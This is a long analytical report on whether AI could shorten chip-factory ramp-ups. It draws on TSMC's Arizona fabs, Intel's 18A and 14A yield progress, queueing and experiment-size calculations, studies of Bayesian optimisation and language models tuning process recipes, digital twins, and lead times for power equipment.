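In 2022, TSMC planned to start production at the second factory in 2026, but the date later slipped to 2028. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026) reports that in January 2026 TSMC moved the date up to the second half of 2027 because American customers wanted chips sooner. Starting earlier required no new knowledge about 3 nm chips. The building had been finished but not yet equipped, so at least part of the delay reflected TSMC's priorities.

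A planned factory in Taiwan suggests how much location matters. In October 2026, TSMC announced an additional 3 nm factory in Tainan, to reach volume production in the first half of 2028. *台积电法说会*, Zhang's Chinese-language report on the company's earnings call, gives both this date and the third-quarter target for Arizona. If TSMC keeps to this plan, Tainan will take 15 to 20 months from announcement to volume production. The second Arizona factory, which uses the same generation of process, will have taken more than four and a half years from the start of construction. The Tainan date is only a target, and work on the site may have begun before the announcement. Even so, the difference of about three years is far too large to be explained by the chemistry of making chips.

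Permits explain part of the time taken in Arizona. TSMC began building the third factory within hours of receiving its permit, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Starts Building US Chip Factory Within Hours Of Receiving Permit*, which suggests that the builders had been waiting for it. An AI system could prepare an application faster and with fewer mistakes, but how long officials take to approve it depends on the law and on how many other applications are waiting.

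### How much delay remains

The best estimate of how long a new factory takes to ramp up a process that is already mastered comes from the first Arizona factory, which went from first wafers to volume production in six to eight months. An advanced chip takes roughly three months to pass through such a factory, so there was time for only two or three complete production cycles in sequence, although engineers can measure wafers partway through and run many batches at once. Customers also had to check that their own designs worked when made on the new line.

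Even a perfect copy needs one complete round before anyone can test a finished chip. If AI had made all the later rounds unnecessary, it would have saved three to five months. That would have cut this stage by at least half, but TSMC had already spent nearly four years getting to the first wafer. Physical steps account for most of the time that would remain in this stage, apart from any time wafers spend in queues.

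TSMC plans to start volume production at the second factory a little under a year after it begins installing equipment. That time includes connecting and commissioning the machines and running the first wafers. A company copying a chip process it has already mastered should therefore expect to wait about a year after the building is ready, if the equipment arrives on time. The catch-up period that Intel eliminated was about as long, but during it Intel's factories were already making chips, at lower yields than the original factory.

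These cases probably make transfers look easier than they usually are. Intel and TSMC are among the most experienced chipmakers, and companies say less about transfers that go badly. A factory that has to learn a process for the first time, as Intel's did with its 18A chips, may need many more rounds.

### What had to travel with people

*Tacit knowledge* is knowledge that people use in their work but have not written down, and often couldn't write down completely. In Arizona, TSMC's most urgent shortage of it was in installing equipment. The company had the drawings and the recipe, and had installed the same kind of equipment many times, but the people who had done so were in Taiwan. TSMC moved their knowledge by sending them to train American workers.

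The battery maker A123 Systems similarly relied on Korean engineers who already knew the process to build a bigger American version of its South Korean plant, according to the encyclopedia article *Copy Exactly!*. Appleyard and colleagues found better results where development and production shared a site, perhaps for the same reason, since an engineer could walk over and look. But a shared site also means the same water, air and power supply, so the correlation can't show how much was due to contact between people.

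Intel relied on visits too. Engineers from development and production inspected both lines together and wrote down every difference they found. They also had to match the way people worked, including how often and how carefully they serviced the machines. A camera could record these things, and AI could compare thousands of hours of video from two factories, more than a visiting engineer could. The comparison might have shown that technicians in one factory tightened fittings in a different order. It would still be unclear whether that mattered, but the easiest response might be to copy the order anyway.

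If robots installed the equipment, a company could send their trained software to a new site in minutes. This would remove much of the shortage of skilled workers that delayed TSMC in 2023, as long as Phoenix had enough robots to run the software. The robots might also need some practice there, since a skill learned in one building may depend on details of that building.

Some of the knowledge that had to move existed only in the equipment. Before the cooling hose caused trouble, no engineer at the original factory knew that its length mattered, so no interview or training course would have passed this on. The new factory could get the setting right by installing a hose of the same length.

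## Intel's 18A chip process: how fast a factory can learn to make good chips

When Intel started making chips with 18A, its newest process, in 2025, no factory had yet mastered the process, so Intel had none to copy. It had also made two basic changes at once. The gate that switches a transistor's current on and off now wraps all the way round the channel the current flows through, and power arrives through wiring on the back of the wafer instead of sharing the front with the signals. No other company was selling chips that combined the two changes, so Intel's engineers had to find most of the faults themselves.

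### From first production to a 70% yield

Intel began making its first 18A product, the laptop processor Panther Lake, in the second half of 2025. By October the company considered Fab 52, its Arizona factory for 18A, fully operational, according to a news report reposted on SemiWiki. Intel's chief financial officer, David Zinsner, told analysts that yields were high enough to ship Panther Lake but too low for normal profit margins. According to the report, yields should bring costs down to the level Intel wanted by the end of 2026, so the ramp-up would continue for more than a year after Intel considered the factory fully operational.

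In November 2025, Intel vice president John Pitzer said that yields were rising by 7% a month and had climbed steadily for seven or eight months, according to TrendForce's *Intel's Two-Front Push* (2025). If he meant percentage points, the yield had already risen by about 50 points and would have approached 100% within months, which doesn't fit Intel's later statements unless progress slowed abruptly. An anonymous poster on SemiWiki reads the figure as relative, so that each month's yield is 1.07 times the last. At that rate, the yield would grow 2.25-fold in a year, from 30% to 68%, for example.

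In January 2026, Zinsner and Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said the first 18A products were shipping. They said yields were in line with Intel's internal plans but still below where Tan wanted them (Tan and Zinsner, 2026, *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments*). Intel's manufacturing division lost $2.5 billion that quarter, $188 million more than in the previous quarter, and Zinsner blamed the increase on the early ramp-up of 18A.

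The news improved in the summer. On 3 July, *Intel 18A wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed, report claims* (Shilov, 2026) relayed a claim that Intel had fixed large differences in yield between wafers and was producing up to 15,000 wafers a month at both 18A sites, in Oregon and Arizona. Later that month, Tan and Zinsner said in their second-quarter comments that 18A output was about 25% above target and more than 50% above the previous quarter. They also said that the cost of the main version of Panther Lake had fallen by roughly half since the start of the year.

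The yield probably less than doubled while the cost of a chip halved. It would have had to double if the cost of processing a wafer had stayed the same, but Zinsner credits higher yields along with shorter cycle times and larger scale, and the last two make each wafer cheaper.

Costs kept falling in the autumn. *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss* (Hsiao, 2026) reported a 40% reduction, which *英特尔18A良率提升成本下降 获微软订单股价反弹* (中财网, 2026) measures from the first quarter of the year. Tan told a conference in Texas on 18 November that the yield was "now at 70%" (Rojas, 2026, *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*). He also said yields had been quite bad when he became chief executive in early 2025.

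By then Intel had signed an outside customer for 18A-P, an improved version of the process. 18A-P had entered *risk production* in June. Stan (2026), in *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer*, describes this stage as making small batches to prove that a process works before mass production.

### From defects to yield

Engineers usually track a young process by its *defect density*, the average number of chip-killing defects per square centimetre of wafer. A typical defect is a stray particle that connects two wires or breaks one. If defects land at random and independently of each other, a chip with area *A* has on average *A·D* of them, where *D* is the defect density. The chip works only if it has none. The Poisson distribution, which describes how often independent random events occur, gives the probability of that:

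*Y* = exp(−*A·D*)

A 1 cm² chip has a yield of 67% at 0.4 defects per cm² and 82% at 0.2. A standard 300 mm wafer holds about 600 such chips, so this reduction in defects adds about 90 good chips per wafer. Yield is lower for larger chips at the same defect density. For a 4 cm² chip, it would be 20% at 0.4 defects per cm² and 45% at 0.2, which is one reason chipmakers build large processors out of several smaller chips.

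The formula also converts Pitzer's 7% a month into a drop in defect density. Raising the yield of a 1 cm² chip by a relative 7% means removing about 0.07 defects per cm². At that pace, the factory would get from 0.4 to 0.2 defects per cm² in three months.

Analysts gave better figures for 18A in July than Tan did in November. According to TechSpot, the research firm BlueFin wrote that 18A had probably reached the lower end of the range typical of mature processes, 0.1 to 0.2 defects per cm². TechNews' *AMD 也下單？傳英特爾 18A 良率升、贏多筆設計訂單* (2026) reports the investment bank KeyBanc's claim that the yield had reached 85%. The table converts each figure into the others' terms, assuming a 1 cm² chip.

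| Who gave the figure | When | Figure given | Yield | Defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueFin | July 2026 | Lower end of 0.1 to 0.2 defects per cm² | About 90% | About 0.1 |
| KeyBanc | July 2026 | 85% yield | 85% | 0.16 |
| Tan | November 2026 | 70% yield | 70% | 0.36 |

The figures could all be right if they measure different things. At 0.1 defects per cm², a chip with an area of 3.6 cm² would have a yield of 70%. Tan may also have used a stricter measure. *Functional yield* counts every chip that passes basic electrical tests, while *parametric yield* counts only those that are also fast enough and use little enough power. 快科技's *英特尔CEO确认：Intel 18A良品率已提升至70% 符合全新制程爬坡阶段预期* (2026) notes that Tan didn't specify which he meant, though people in the industry usually mean functional yield. If Tan did too, the analysts were probably too optimistic, since they were working from outside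 the company and a chief executive trying to win customers has little reason to understate the yield.

### What differences between wafers reveal

The simple formula assumes that every wafer has the same defect density. Suppose instead that half the wafers have 0.1 defects per cm² and the other half have 0.7. The average is still 0.4, but the yield is 90% for the first half and 50% for the second.

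The good wafers show that the process can already reach 90%, so engineers only have to find out what happened differently to the bad ones. Perhaps the bad wafers all went through the same one of eight supposedly identical etching machines. The factory already records which machines each wafer visited and when, and an AI system could search those records in minutes. If every wafer instead had 0.4 defects per cm², they would all share the fault, and engineers would find far fewer clues in the records. They would then have to change something and see what happened.

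This makes wafer-to-wafer variation one of the more promising problems to tackle with better reasoning. It probably delayed Intel considerably, since TechSpot says the yield problems lasted for months before July. But someone still has to confirm the diagnosis, for instance by swapping parts between two machines and processing more wafers.

### Why a learning cycle takes months

A wafer goes through hundreds or even thousands of steps, returning repeatedly to the same types of machine as it gains layers. Engineers can't test whether the transistors and all the wiring work together until the end. If a chip fails, they locate the fault electrically, cut the chip open and look at it under an electron microscope. After they change the process, new wafers have to go through the factory before they can be sure the change worked.

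An advanced chip takes about three months, and sometimes longer, to pass through the factory, as at TSMC's Arizona plant. Zinsner told investors in January 2026 that Intel had begun shifting wafers towards server processors in the third quarter of 2025, but that the additional processors would not leave the factory until late in the first quarter of 2026. Some of that gap of at least five months may reflect a gradual switch, and Intel was still making its server processors on older processes, but 18A is unlikely to be much quicker.

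A factory can improve every month by running overlapping experiments, but the long cycle limits how quickly one lesson can build on another. Suppose, for illustration, that wafers spend three months in the factory and that testing and diagnosis take another month. Only three such cycles could have run in sequence in the 13 months between Zinsner's remarks in October 2025 and Tan's 70% in November 2026. Instant diagnosis would have shortened those three cycles from 12 months to nine. Also halving the time in the factory would have shortened them to four and a half months. If better guesses had then made one cycle unnecessary, the remaining two would have taken three months.

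One way engineers can avoid waiting for finished chips is to run test wafers through only part of the process, called a *short loop*. To study breaks in one layer of wiring, for instance, they can lay down just that layer on a blank wafer and measure whether current flows through it. This takes days instead of months. A short loop misses faults that depend on other layers, such as damage from heat in a later step, and it is useful only if the engineers suspect the right part of the process.

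Engineers can also send experimental batches to the front of every queue, but only a few at a time, because if every batch had priority, none would move faster.

A third method is *in-line inspection*, in which machines scan wafers between steps. It can reveal a sudden increase in particles within hours, before hundreds more wafers have gone through the faulty step. But a scan often cannot show whether a particular flaw will kill the chip, and some electrical faults are not visible. Inspection also takes time. Rahman and colleagues found that the worst bottleneck in Seagate's wafer factory was an inspection step with long queues, and the third worst was a measurement of the wafers' magnetic properties.

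A mistake in a chip's design can add a full cycle even if the factory does everything right, because the corrected design needs new wafers. In a 2024 industry survey cited by Wang, only 14% of chip projects succeeded with their first version, though the survey's sponsor sells design software and has an interest in making the problem look large. Intel's Core Series 3 processors went on sale in their first version, according to Tan and Zinsner's July comments. AI that found more design mistakes before production would save months.

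### How much waiting a factory could remove

The Seagate data give an idea of how much of a wafer's time in production is physically necessary. Processing took about 113 hours of the mean 561.8-hour cycle time, and queueing took about 162 hours.

If wafers spent all their time in machines, they would finish in 113 hours, almost five times faster. At the same ratio, a chip that takes three months would still need at least about 18 days. This is only a rough guide to 18A, because Seagate's line uses older 200 mm wafers and its typical route has 646 steps, fewer than an advanced processor needs.

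No factory could get all the way down to this floor, partly because robots need time to move and load wafers. Queues are also hard to eliminate. They form because work arrives unevenly at machines that are too expensive to leave idle. A standard approximation from queueing theory, which Rahman and colleagues use as one of their points of comparison, is

average wait ≈ *u* / (1 − *u*) × *v* × average processing time

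Here *u* is the share of time the machine is busy, and *v* measures how irregular the arrivals and processing times are. With *v* = 1, wafers wait nine times as long as their processing takes if the machine is busy 90% of the time. At 50%, the wait equals the processing time. Going from 90% to 50% with the same amount of work would require 1.8 times as many machines. Rahman and colleagues warn that the formula's assumptions often fail in chip factories, but waits do rise steeply as machines approach full use.

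Software could instead reduce *v* without new machines. If it halved *v* by predicting breakdowns and releasing batches more evenly, the average wait would also halve. AI could also shorten holds by deciding sooner what to do with each batch.

Some time savings already seem possible. The fastest of Seagate's batches took 235 hours, less than half the average, and the slowest took 1,096. Part of this difference must come from the batches following seven different routes. Rahman and colleagues estimate that halving the waits at the five worst steps would cut the average cycle time by about 19%. Halving all the queueing in the factory would save only 14%, so their estimate must include some other delays, such as holds.

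A factory can also shorten processing time somewhat by using smaller batches. Many machines handle one wafer at a time, so the first wafer in a batch of 25 has to wait for the other 24 before the batch moves on. But smaller batches require more trips by the robots that carry them and more changes of settings, which would reduce the factory's total output. That may be worthwhile for a few experimental wafers early in a ramp-up, when what the factory learns from them is worth more than the chips.

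### How many wafers an experiment needs

Even if cycle times fell a great deal, engineers would still need enough wafers to distinguish a real improvement from luck. Suppose they want to know whether an extra cleaning step raises the yield. They process some wafers with it and some without it, and compare the average yields. The number of wafers needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 1.28)² × (spread / gain)²

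The spread is the standard deviation of yield from wafer to wafer, and the gain is the smallest improvement the engineers want to detect. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5% when the cleaning step makes no difference. The 1.28 gives a 90% chance of detecting the gain if it is real.

For a gain of 2 percentage points, each group needs about 336 wafers if the spread is 8 points and about 84 if it is 4 points. These inputs are illustrative, because chipmakers rarely publish how much their yields vary, but halving the spread cuts the number of wafers to a quarter whatever the values. If Intel did fix its wafer-to-wafer variation in July, its later experiments should have needed far fewer wafers for the same certainty.

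Even a brilliant engineer with only ten wafers in each group could not reliably detect a gain of 2 points by studying the yields more closely. With a spread of 8 points, chance alone would typically make the two averages differ by about 3.6 points.

Detecting a 10-point improvement in yield would take only about 14 wafers per group, while detecting a one-point improvement would take more than 1,300. Early in a ramp-up, when a single fault may lower yield by many points, a few wafers can confirm that a fix works, and engineers spend most of their time coming up with the fix. Later, when only small faults remain, they need many wafers to tell whether each fix worked.

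Whether this slows the ramp-up depends on how many wafers the factory can process. An experiment with two groups of 336 wafers uses 672, less than two days' output at 15,000 a month. On a pilot line that makes 1,000 a month, it would use two-thirds of a month's capacity. The experiment doesn't necessarily lengthen the cycle, since the wafers can go through together, but the line could run only one or two like it at a time.

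The calculation also treats wafers as independent, but wafers in the same batch visit the same machines on the same day. If all the wafers with the new cleaning step came from one batch and all the others from another, a problem with one machine that day could look like an effect of the cleaning. Engineers avoid this by splitting each batch between the two groups, so that any such problem affects both. If half of the variance (the square of the spread) comes from differences between batches, splitting each batch also halves the number of wafers needed, from 336 per group to 168.

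Careful thought can save wafers in other ways. Engineers can measure the resistance of the wires instead of counting working chips, which may show the effect of a change much more clearly. They can also test several changes on the same wafers and use software to help choose which changes to try. But measurements of final yield will always contain some noise. With 600 chips per wafer and an expected yield of 70%, random defects alone will make the yield vary by almost 2 points from wafer to wafer, even if the factory treats every wafer identically. Detecting a 2-point gain would then take nearly 20 wafers per group.

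### Faster progress on 14A

Intel's next process, 14A, seems to be improving faster than 18A did. Tan said in July 2026 that 14A was ahead of 18A at a comparable stage in both defect density and transistor performance. In August, Zinsner told an investor conference that 14A's defects were falling faster than Intel had planned and faster than on any of its processes since 22nm, which dates from around 2010. *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) points out that Zinsner was comparing rates of improvement, so 14A may have more defects than 22nm had at that stage. Inspection machines have also changed since 2010, and Intel may now count different flaws as defects.

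The comparison with 18A is more useful because the two processes are only a few years apart and 14A further develops the same kinds of transistor and power wiring. A likely explanation is that Intel's engineers are reusing what they learned on 18A, which would mean that a lack of knowledge caused much of the earlier delay. But Tan said in January that Intel had also simplified 14A's process flow, which leaves fewer opportunities for defects however much the engineers know. Better machines could also have helped, and Intel has not published figures that would separate these causes.

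The faster progress has not yet brought 14A's launch forward. In July, Intel still planned to start risk production in the second half of 2027 and high-volume production in 2028. It was also ordering machines and speeding up work on its clean rooms, the dust-free halls where chipmakers process wafers. A lower defect density will not get the machines delivered or the clean rooms finished any sooner.

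## Engineers and algorithms tuning a chip-etching step

A chip process such as Intel's 18A has hundreds of steps, and engineers have to find machine settings for each one, often by trial and error. *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) tested whether algorithms could choose these trials better than experienced engineers. The researchers worked at Lam Research, which makes etching machines.

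### The contest

The task was to etch a deep, narrow hole in a layer of silicon dioxide. A plasma (a gas of charged and highly reactive particles) eats into the layer through an opening in a protective mask. Players chose a *recipe* of 11 settings, including the pressure, the flows of five gases and the wafer's temperature. To win, a player needed a recipe that met six requirements at once. For example, the hole had to be 2,250 to 2,750 nanometres deep and 190 to 210 nanometres wide at the top. Of 35,000 random recipes, about one (0.003%) met all six.

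The contest took place on a simulator, because real wafers would have cost too much and varied too much for a fair comparison. Players paid a notional $1,000 per recipe for the wafer and measurements, plus $1,000 per batch of recipes for machine time.

Six engineers with doctorates took part, three with more than seven years of experience and three with less than one. They usually changed one or two settings at a time and tried about four recipes per batch. All improved quickly at first, then struggled to meet all six requirements at once. Senior engineers spent about half as much as junior ones to make the same progress. The best of them hit the target for $105,000. *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* (Gu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) reports that this took 84 trials, which fits the cost if the engineer ran them in 21 batches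 of four.

### How Bayesian optimisation works

The engineers' opponents were three versions of *Bayesian optimisation*, a common method of searching for good settings when each trial is expensive. It works as follows:

1. Run some initial trials, usually scattered across the allowed range.
2. Fit a statistical model that predicts the result of any untried recipe and estimates how uncertain the prediction is.
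3. Score the untried recipes, favouring those with good predictions and those with high uncertainty, and run the one with the best score.
4. Add the result to the data and go back to step 2, until a recipe meets the target or the money runs out.

The most successful of the three algorithms used a model called a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar recipes give similar results. After a single trial without measurement noise, its predictions for another recipe are

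prediction = starting guess + *ρ* × (trial result − starting guess)

uncertainty = starting uncertainty × √(1 − *ρ*²)

Here *ρ* is the assumed correlation between the two recipes' results. It is close to 1 if the recipes are nearly the same and close to 0 if they have little in common.

Suppose the result is a distance from the target, so lower is better. The starting guess is 10 for every recipe, with an uncertainty of 4, and the first trial gives 4. A similar recipe, with *ρ* = 0.8, then has a prediction of 5.2 and an uncertainty of 2.4. A very different one, with *ρ* = 0.1, has a prediction of 9.4 and an uncertainty of almost 4. The algorithm runs the recipe with the lowest value of

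score = prediction − *κ* × uncertainty

With *κ* = 1, the similar recipe has the better (lower) score, 2.8 against 5.4, but with *κ* = 3 the different recipe does, −2.5 against −2.0. A higher *κ* therefore makes the algorithm explore more and refine its best recipe less.

Prior knowledge shapes the starting guess, the correlations and the range of recipes to search. Lam's algorithms had no previous training and began with assumptions that favoured no recipe over another. They also had to search an enormous range of recipes. Just two possible values for each of the 11 settings would give 2,048 recipes.

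### What the engineer's knowledge was worth

Each algorithm ran 100 times. Each run started with 32 scattered recipes and then tried one at a time, and Kanarik and colleagues generally stopped it once it had cost as much as the best engineer had spent. Only 13 of the 300 runs beat the engineer, 11 of them by the algorithm with the Gaussian process. The researchers let one of the unsuccessful runs continue past that limit, and it reached the target at a cost of $739,000, enough for between 350 and 400 recipes at the contest's prices.

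They then gave the algorithms the best engineer's early results, along with a narrower range for each setting. With the smallest amount of data, the three algorithms beat the engineer in 20%, 43% and 42% of attempts. Handing over somewhat later worked best. The Gaussian-process algorithm then had a median cost of $52,000, including the engineer's trials, about half of what the engineer spent alone. Handing over even later raised the cost, because the engineer's fine-tuning cost money and gave the algorithm little useful information.

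The narrower range helped even when recipes were chosen at random. About 0.27% of random recipes within it met the target, roughly 90 times the share in the full range, though the full-range share rests on about one success. Kanarik and colleagues estimate that random guessing within the narrower range would beat the engineer 13% of the time, slightly more often than the best algorithm did in the full range. That estimate excludes whatever the engineer spent working out where to look.

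The engineer only needed to know one promising region, not where all the good recipes were. Judging by the ranges that Gu and colleagues reprint, the engineer had narrowed the search to about 1/30,000 of the possible recipes. This raised the share of good recipes by far less than 30,000-fold, so most good recipes must have been outside that region.

A better reasoner might start closer to the target than this engineer did, and might not even need a separate search algorithm. But Kanarik and colleagues argue that any model will need new data near the target, where the settings interact in complicated ways. This seems right for processes that nobody can simulate accurately, although we can't infer from it whether the minimum number of trials is three or 30.

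Halving the cost also doesn't necessarily halve the time. If the engineer spent $20,000 of the $52,000 on four batches of four recipes, the remaining $32,000 would be enough for the algorithm to try 16 recipes one after another. That makes 20 successive rounds, against 21 for the engineer alone, so at one day per round the collaboration would save one day. Versions of Bayesian optimisation that propose several recipes at once would save more time, but they have to choose each batch before any of its results are available.

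### From engineers to language models

Lam said in a 2023 press release, reprinted in *AI for IC process technology development*, that it was applying the study's lessons to its own development work. Researchers have since tried other ways to give algorithms a better starting point.

Gu and colleagues, one of whom works at Lam, trained a neural network to imitate the etching process and a second one to work backwards from the desired hole to a recipe. They then needed only five trials on the machine, which was itself simulated. Comparing this with the engineer's 84 trials is unfair, because the count of five leaves out the data used to train the first network. The method looks more useful for a factory that already has plenty of data and wants to make a slightly different product.

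Language models have some knowledge of chemistry and engineering. In *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models*, Yanguas-Gil (2026) had OpenAI's 2025 models o3 and GPT-5 tune a simulated process that deposits a film about one atomic layer at a time. The process alternates two gases, and each dose has to last long enough to cover the surface without wasting time. The models had no data on this process. They finished after about 5 to 26 trials on average, in two to eight rounds, but their answers varied a good deal from run to run.

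The first guess mattered here too. On a slow-reacting process, GPT-5 needed about 8 trials when it started with doses of two seconds and 18 when it started with doses of 0.2 seconds. When it started with the shorter doses, it also tended to stop too early, with the film growing at 86% of the full rate on average. This problem was much easier than Lam's, with two settings instead of 11. Newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes.

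*La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes experiments in which a language model combined with Bayesian optimisation did better than Bayesian optimisation alone, especially when the model's hypotheses guided the first trials. This is Lam's arrangement with a language model in place of the engineer. In some of the experiments, the language model did at least as well without the optimiser.

People can also learn from the algorithm. Kanarik and colleagues expected engineers to distrust recipes without an explanation. In *Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films*, researchers drew a simple rule from an optimiser's experiments on growing gallium oxide films. A person following the rule without an optimiser nearly matched the algorithm's best result in 58 runs.

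### Three weeks with a real laser

Leeftink, Doll and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing*, tried Bayesian optimisation on an industrial machine that cuts wafers into chips. Its laser makes three passes. The first cuts shallow grooves in the top layers, the second cuts through the wafer, and the third melts the edges again to repair damage. Together the passes have 11 settings, which engineers usually take two to four weeks to adapt to a new product.

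The team saved measurement time by splitting the search into two stages. In the first stage, a technician only inspected the cuts under a microscope. Once the algorithm had found a promising region, the technician also broke at least 20 chips per recipe to measure their strength. On production wafers, the search took 117 trials in the first stage and 57 in the second.

The experiment lasted about three weeks, so it saved little or no time compared with an engineer. It also used four wafers, while an engineer typically uses two or three. But it needed only a technician to run it, and the machine could cut 3.25 wafers an hour with the resulting recipe, compared with 3.01 using an engineer's original recipe. An engineer then refined the algorithm's recipe and reached 4.03 wafers an hour, 34% more than with the original, with no clear loss of strength. This order, with the algorithm first and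 the engineer second, was the reverse of Lam's.

The team ran 174 trials in three weeks, or about eight a day. Most of that time probably went on cutting, inspecting and breaking chips. An algorithm that needed half as many trials would have shortened the work, and a robot that did the measurements overnight might have too, but an algorithm that only computed faster would not have.

### Virtual twins

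If a simulation is accurate enough, engineers can run many of their trials on a computer. A *virtual twin* is a model of a particular process or machine, adjusted to match measurements from the real one. Hargrove, Wen and colleagues, who work for Coventor, Lam's simulation company, blame the usual "build, test, and wait" approach for much of the delay and extra cost in developing chips.

Lam's contest simulator, for example, first converts the 11 settings into about a dozen physical quantities, such as the number of ions hitting the wafer. It then calculates how many particles reach each point on the surface of the hole and moves the surface accordingly, repeating these two steps until the hole is deep enough. Simulating one recipe takes less than ten minutes.

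Some quantities, such as how readily a molecule sticks to the wall of the hole, are hard to calculate from theory. Engineers therefore *calibrate* the twin by etching real wafers with several recipes, measuring the holes, and adjusting the uncertain quantities until the simulated holes match the real ones. They can then check the twin against other recipes. Lam's team adjusted the contest simulator only until it showed the right general behaviour, and the summary of a later APS talk, *Human-Machine Collaboration in Semiconductor Process Development*, describes it as "not precisely predictive". Lam claims that some of its other models are accurate to better than a nanometre.

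In Semiconductor Engineering's recent *Accelerating GAA Logic Yield Optimization With Digital Twins*, Lam describes a digital twin, or simulation, of the full manufacturing process for the same general type of transistor as Intel's 18A. Lam calibrated the twin with measurements from real wafers, then used machine learning to adjust the process to reduce several kinds of failure at once. The share of simulated structures that passed rose from 1.6% to 87.2%. These are the vendor's own figures, and they come from the simulation, not from wafers made with the new settings.

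Lam's engineers had defined more than ten kinds of failure for the digital twin to detect. The simulation will not show a failure that depends on something outside the model's equations, however many virtual wafers the engineers run. Intel's engineers, for instance, would have had no reason to include the length of a cooling hose in a twin until that length caused trouble.

Calibration can even hide an omission. Suppose residue on a chamber's walls slows etching by 10%, and the model ignores residue. Engineers might compensate by adjusting how readily the simulated gas reacts with the wafer, and the model would then predict the correct depth until somebody cleaned the chamber. Because the model would keep matching data from the dirty chamber, engineers would need wafers etched in a clean one to expose the mistake.

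A twin can still help with faults it doesn't model. If a real hole differs from the simulated one even though the settings and calibration are right, the engineers know to look for a cause missing from the model, but they still have to find it in the factory.

### AI tools for finding causes

Other AI tools are used to find the causes of defects. *SemiFA* (Kaushik, 2026) describes a system that combines images of a defective wafer with machine sensor data and similar past cases. It writes a report with likely causes and suggested changes in 48 seconds. This part of the work can take an expert several hours.

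The full investigation usually takes days to weeks because it also includes confirming the failure and physically examining the chip. If it takes 40 working hours, and the review and report take four of them, doing both instantly would save 10%. Better reasoning could save more if it helped engineers decide which physical tests to skip.

It is also unclear how often the system finds the true cause. Kaushik used 930 public and synthetic images with explanations written by a language model, and another language model graded the system's reasoning. The evaluation did not involve fixing a fault on a production line and checking whether the yield improved.

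Evidence from working companies is more realistic but doesn't measure the time saved either. *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on two real failures from the nightly tests at Westermo, a network equipment maker. Six practitioners judged how correct and useful the agents' reports were. The agents read test logs, so their task is closer to debugging software than to repairing a factory machine.

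AI can also help with process control, the day-to-day decisions that keep production within limits. Schwarz, Schacht and colleagues (2024), in *Management Decisions in Manufacturing using Causal Machine Learning*, used production data from the LED maker ams Osram to decide which batches should repeat a coating step. Workers repeat the step more often on bad batches, so a simple comparison can make it look less effective than it is. The researchers corrected for this and report a yield improvement of 2–3%. This useful gain comes from better decisions about individual batches, not from finding faults sooner.

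Vendors make bolder claims. Zensar (2026), an IT services company, says software that links defects to earlier process steps cuts the time to find a cause from weeks to days, but gives no data. It also says most chip factories still use only dashboards that collect their data in one place. Intel says in a conference summary that AI speeds up its root-cause analysis, but gives no figures. Published before-and-after measurements seem scarce, perhaps because chipmakers treat them as trade secrets.

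### Faster masks, same wafers

In computational lithography, much faster computing can have little effect on the length of a learning cycle. Chipmakers project circuit patterns onto wafers through masks, but the details are so small that the light distorts them. Engineers adjust the shapes on the mask to compensate, which takes an enormous amount of computing. In 2024, Nvidia and TSMC reported that Nvidia's processors made these calculations roughly 40 to 60 times faster. Nvidia sells the processors, so the figure comes partly from a vendor.

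Suppose a calculation takes two weeks and the wafers then need three months in the factory. Making the calculation fifty times faster cuts it to under seven hours, but the total time falls only from 15 weeks to about 13.

The faster calculation could save more time indirectly, because engineers could check more versions of a mask before making it, and avoiding one faulty mask might save a whole trip through the factory. *VPEvolve* (2026) describes a language-model agent that writes the recipes controlling mask-correction software. The agent could run a commercial tool up to ten times per case, and it kept notes on which changes had worked and under what conditions. Its recipes produced smaller worst-case errors in the position of printed edges than those from seven other methods, including Bayesian optimisation. All the trials were run in software, so they don't show how many wafers such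 an agent would save.

### The two gains compared

The table lists the main figures for each gain.

| Gain | Source | Where | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer trials | Kanarik and colleagues | Simulated etching | Best engineer alone | Half the cost |
| Fewer trials | Gu and colleagues | Simulated etching | Best engineer alone | 5 trials instead of 84, not counting training data |
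| Fewer trials | Leeftink and colleagues | Real laser machine | An engineer's usual 2–4 weeks | 174 trials in about 3 weeks |
| Faster diagnosis | Kaushik | Public and synthetic images | Several hours of expert review | 48 seconds |
| Faster diagnosis | Zensar (vendor) | No data given | Weeks | Days |

The evidence for fewer trials is stronger, since researchers checked the recipes against a fixed target and, in the laser experiment, tested them on real wafers. But none of it shows that a factory can halve its successive learning cycles, as the invented plant at the start of this report did. In Lam's contest, the cost fell by half but the number of rounds may have hardly changed, and the laser experiment took as long as an engineer. For diagnosis, the 48 seconds measure how fast a system writes a report, which is useful only if it names the right cause.

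## Equipment delivery: transformers, gas turbines and xAI's Memphis data centre

Running fewer trials or diagnosing problems faster doesn't help a plant that is still waiting for its electrical equipment. Large factories and data centres draw grid power through *large power transformers*, which reduce the high voltage of long-distance lines to a level the site can use. Sites that generate their own power often need gas turbines. In 2026, buyers of either usually waited two years or more, and for much of that time nobody was working on their order.

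### Lead times in 2026

Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap* gives average lead times in the second quarter of 2025 of 128 weeks for power transformers and 143 weeks for generator step-up transformers, which raise a power station's output to grid voltage. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* still puts 2026 lead times at over 12 months for most power transformers and over 24 months for the largest. By April 2026 the South Korean maker HD Hyundai Electric had filled most of its production slots through 2030, according to Asia Business Daily's *If You Order Now, Delivery Takes 4-5 Years*.

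Gas turbines can take even longer. Penrod (2026) reports in *Siemens' gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing* that Siemens Energy was quoting delivery times of three years or more in August. Martucci (2026) reports in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* that GE Vernova was already taking reservations for delivery in 2031. GE Vernova's 116 GW backlog is almost six years of output at the 20 GW a year it planned to reach in 2026.

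The table estimates how much of each wait is a queue.

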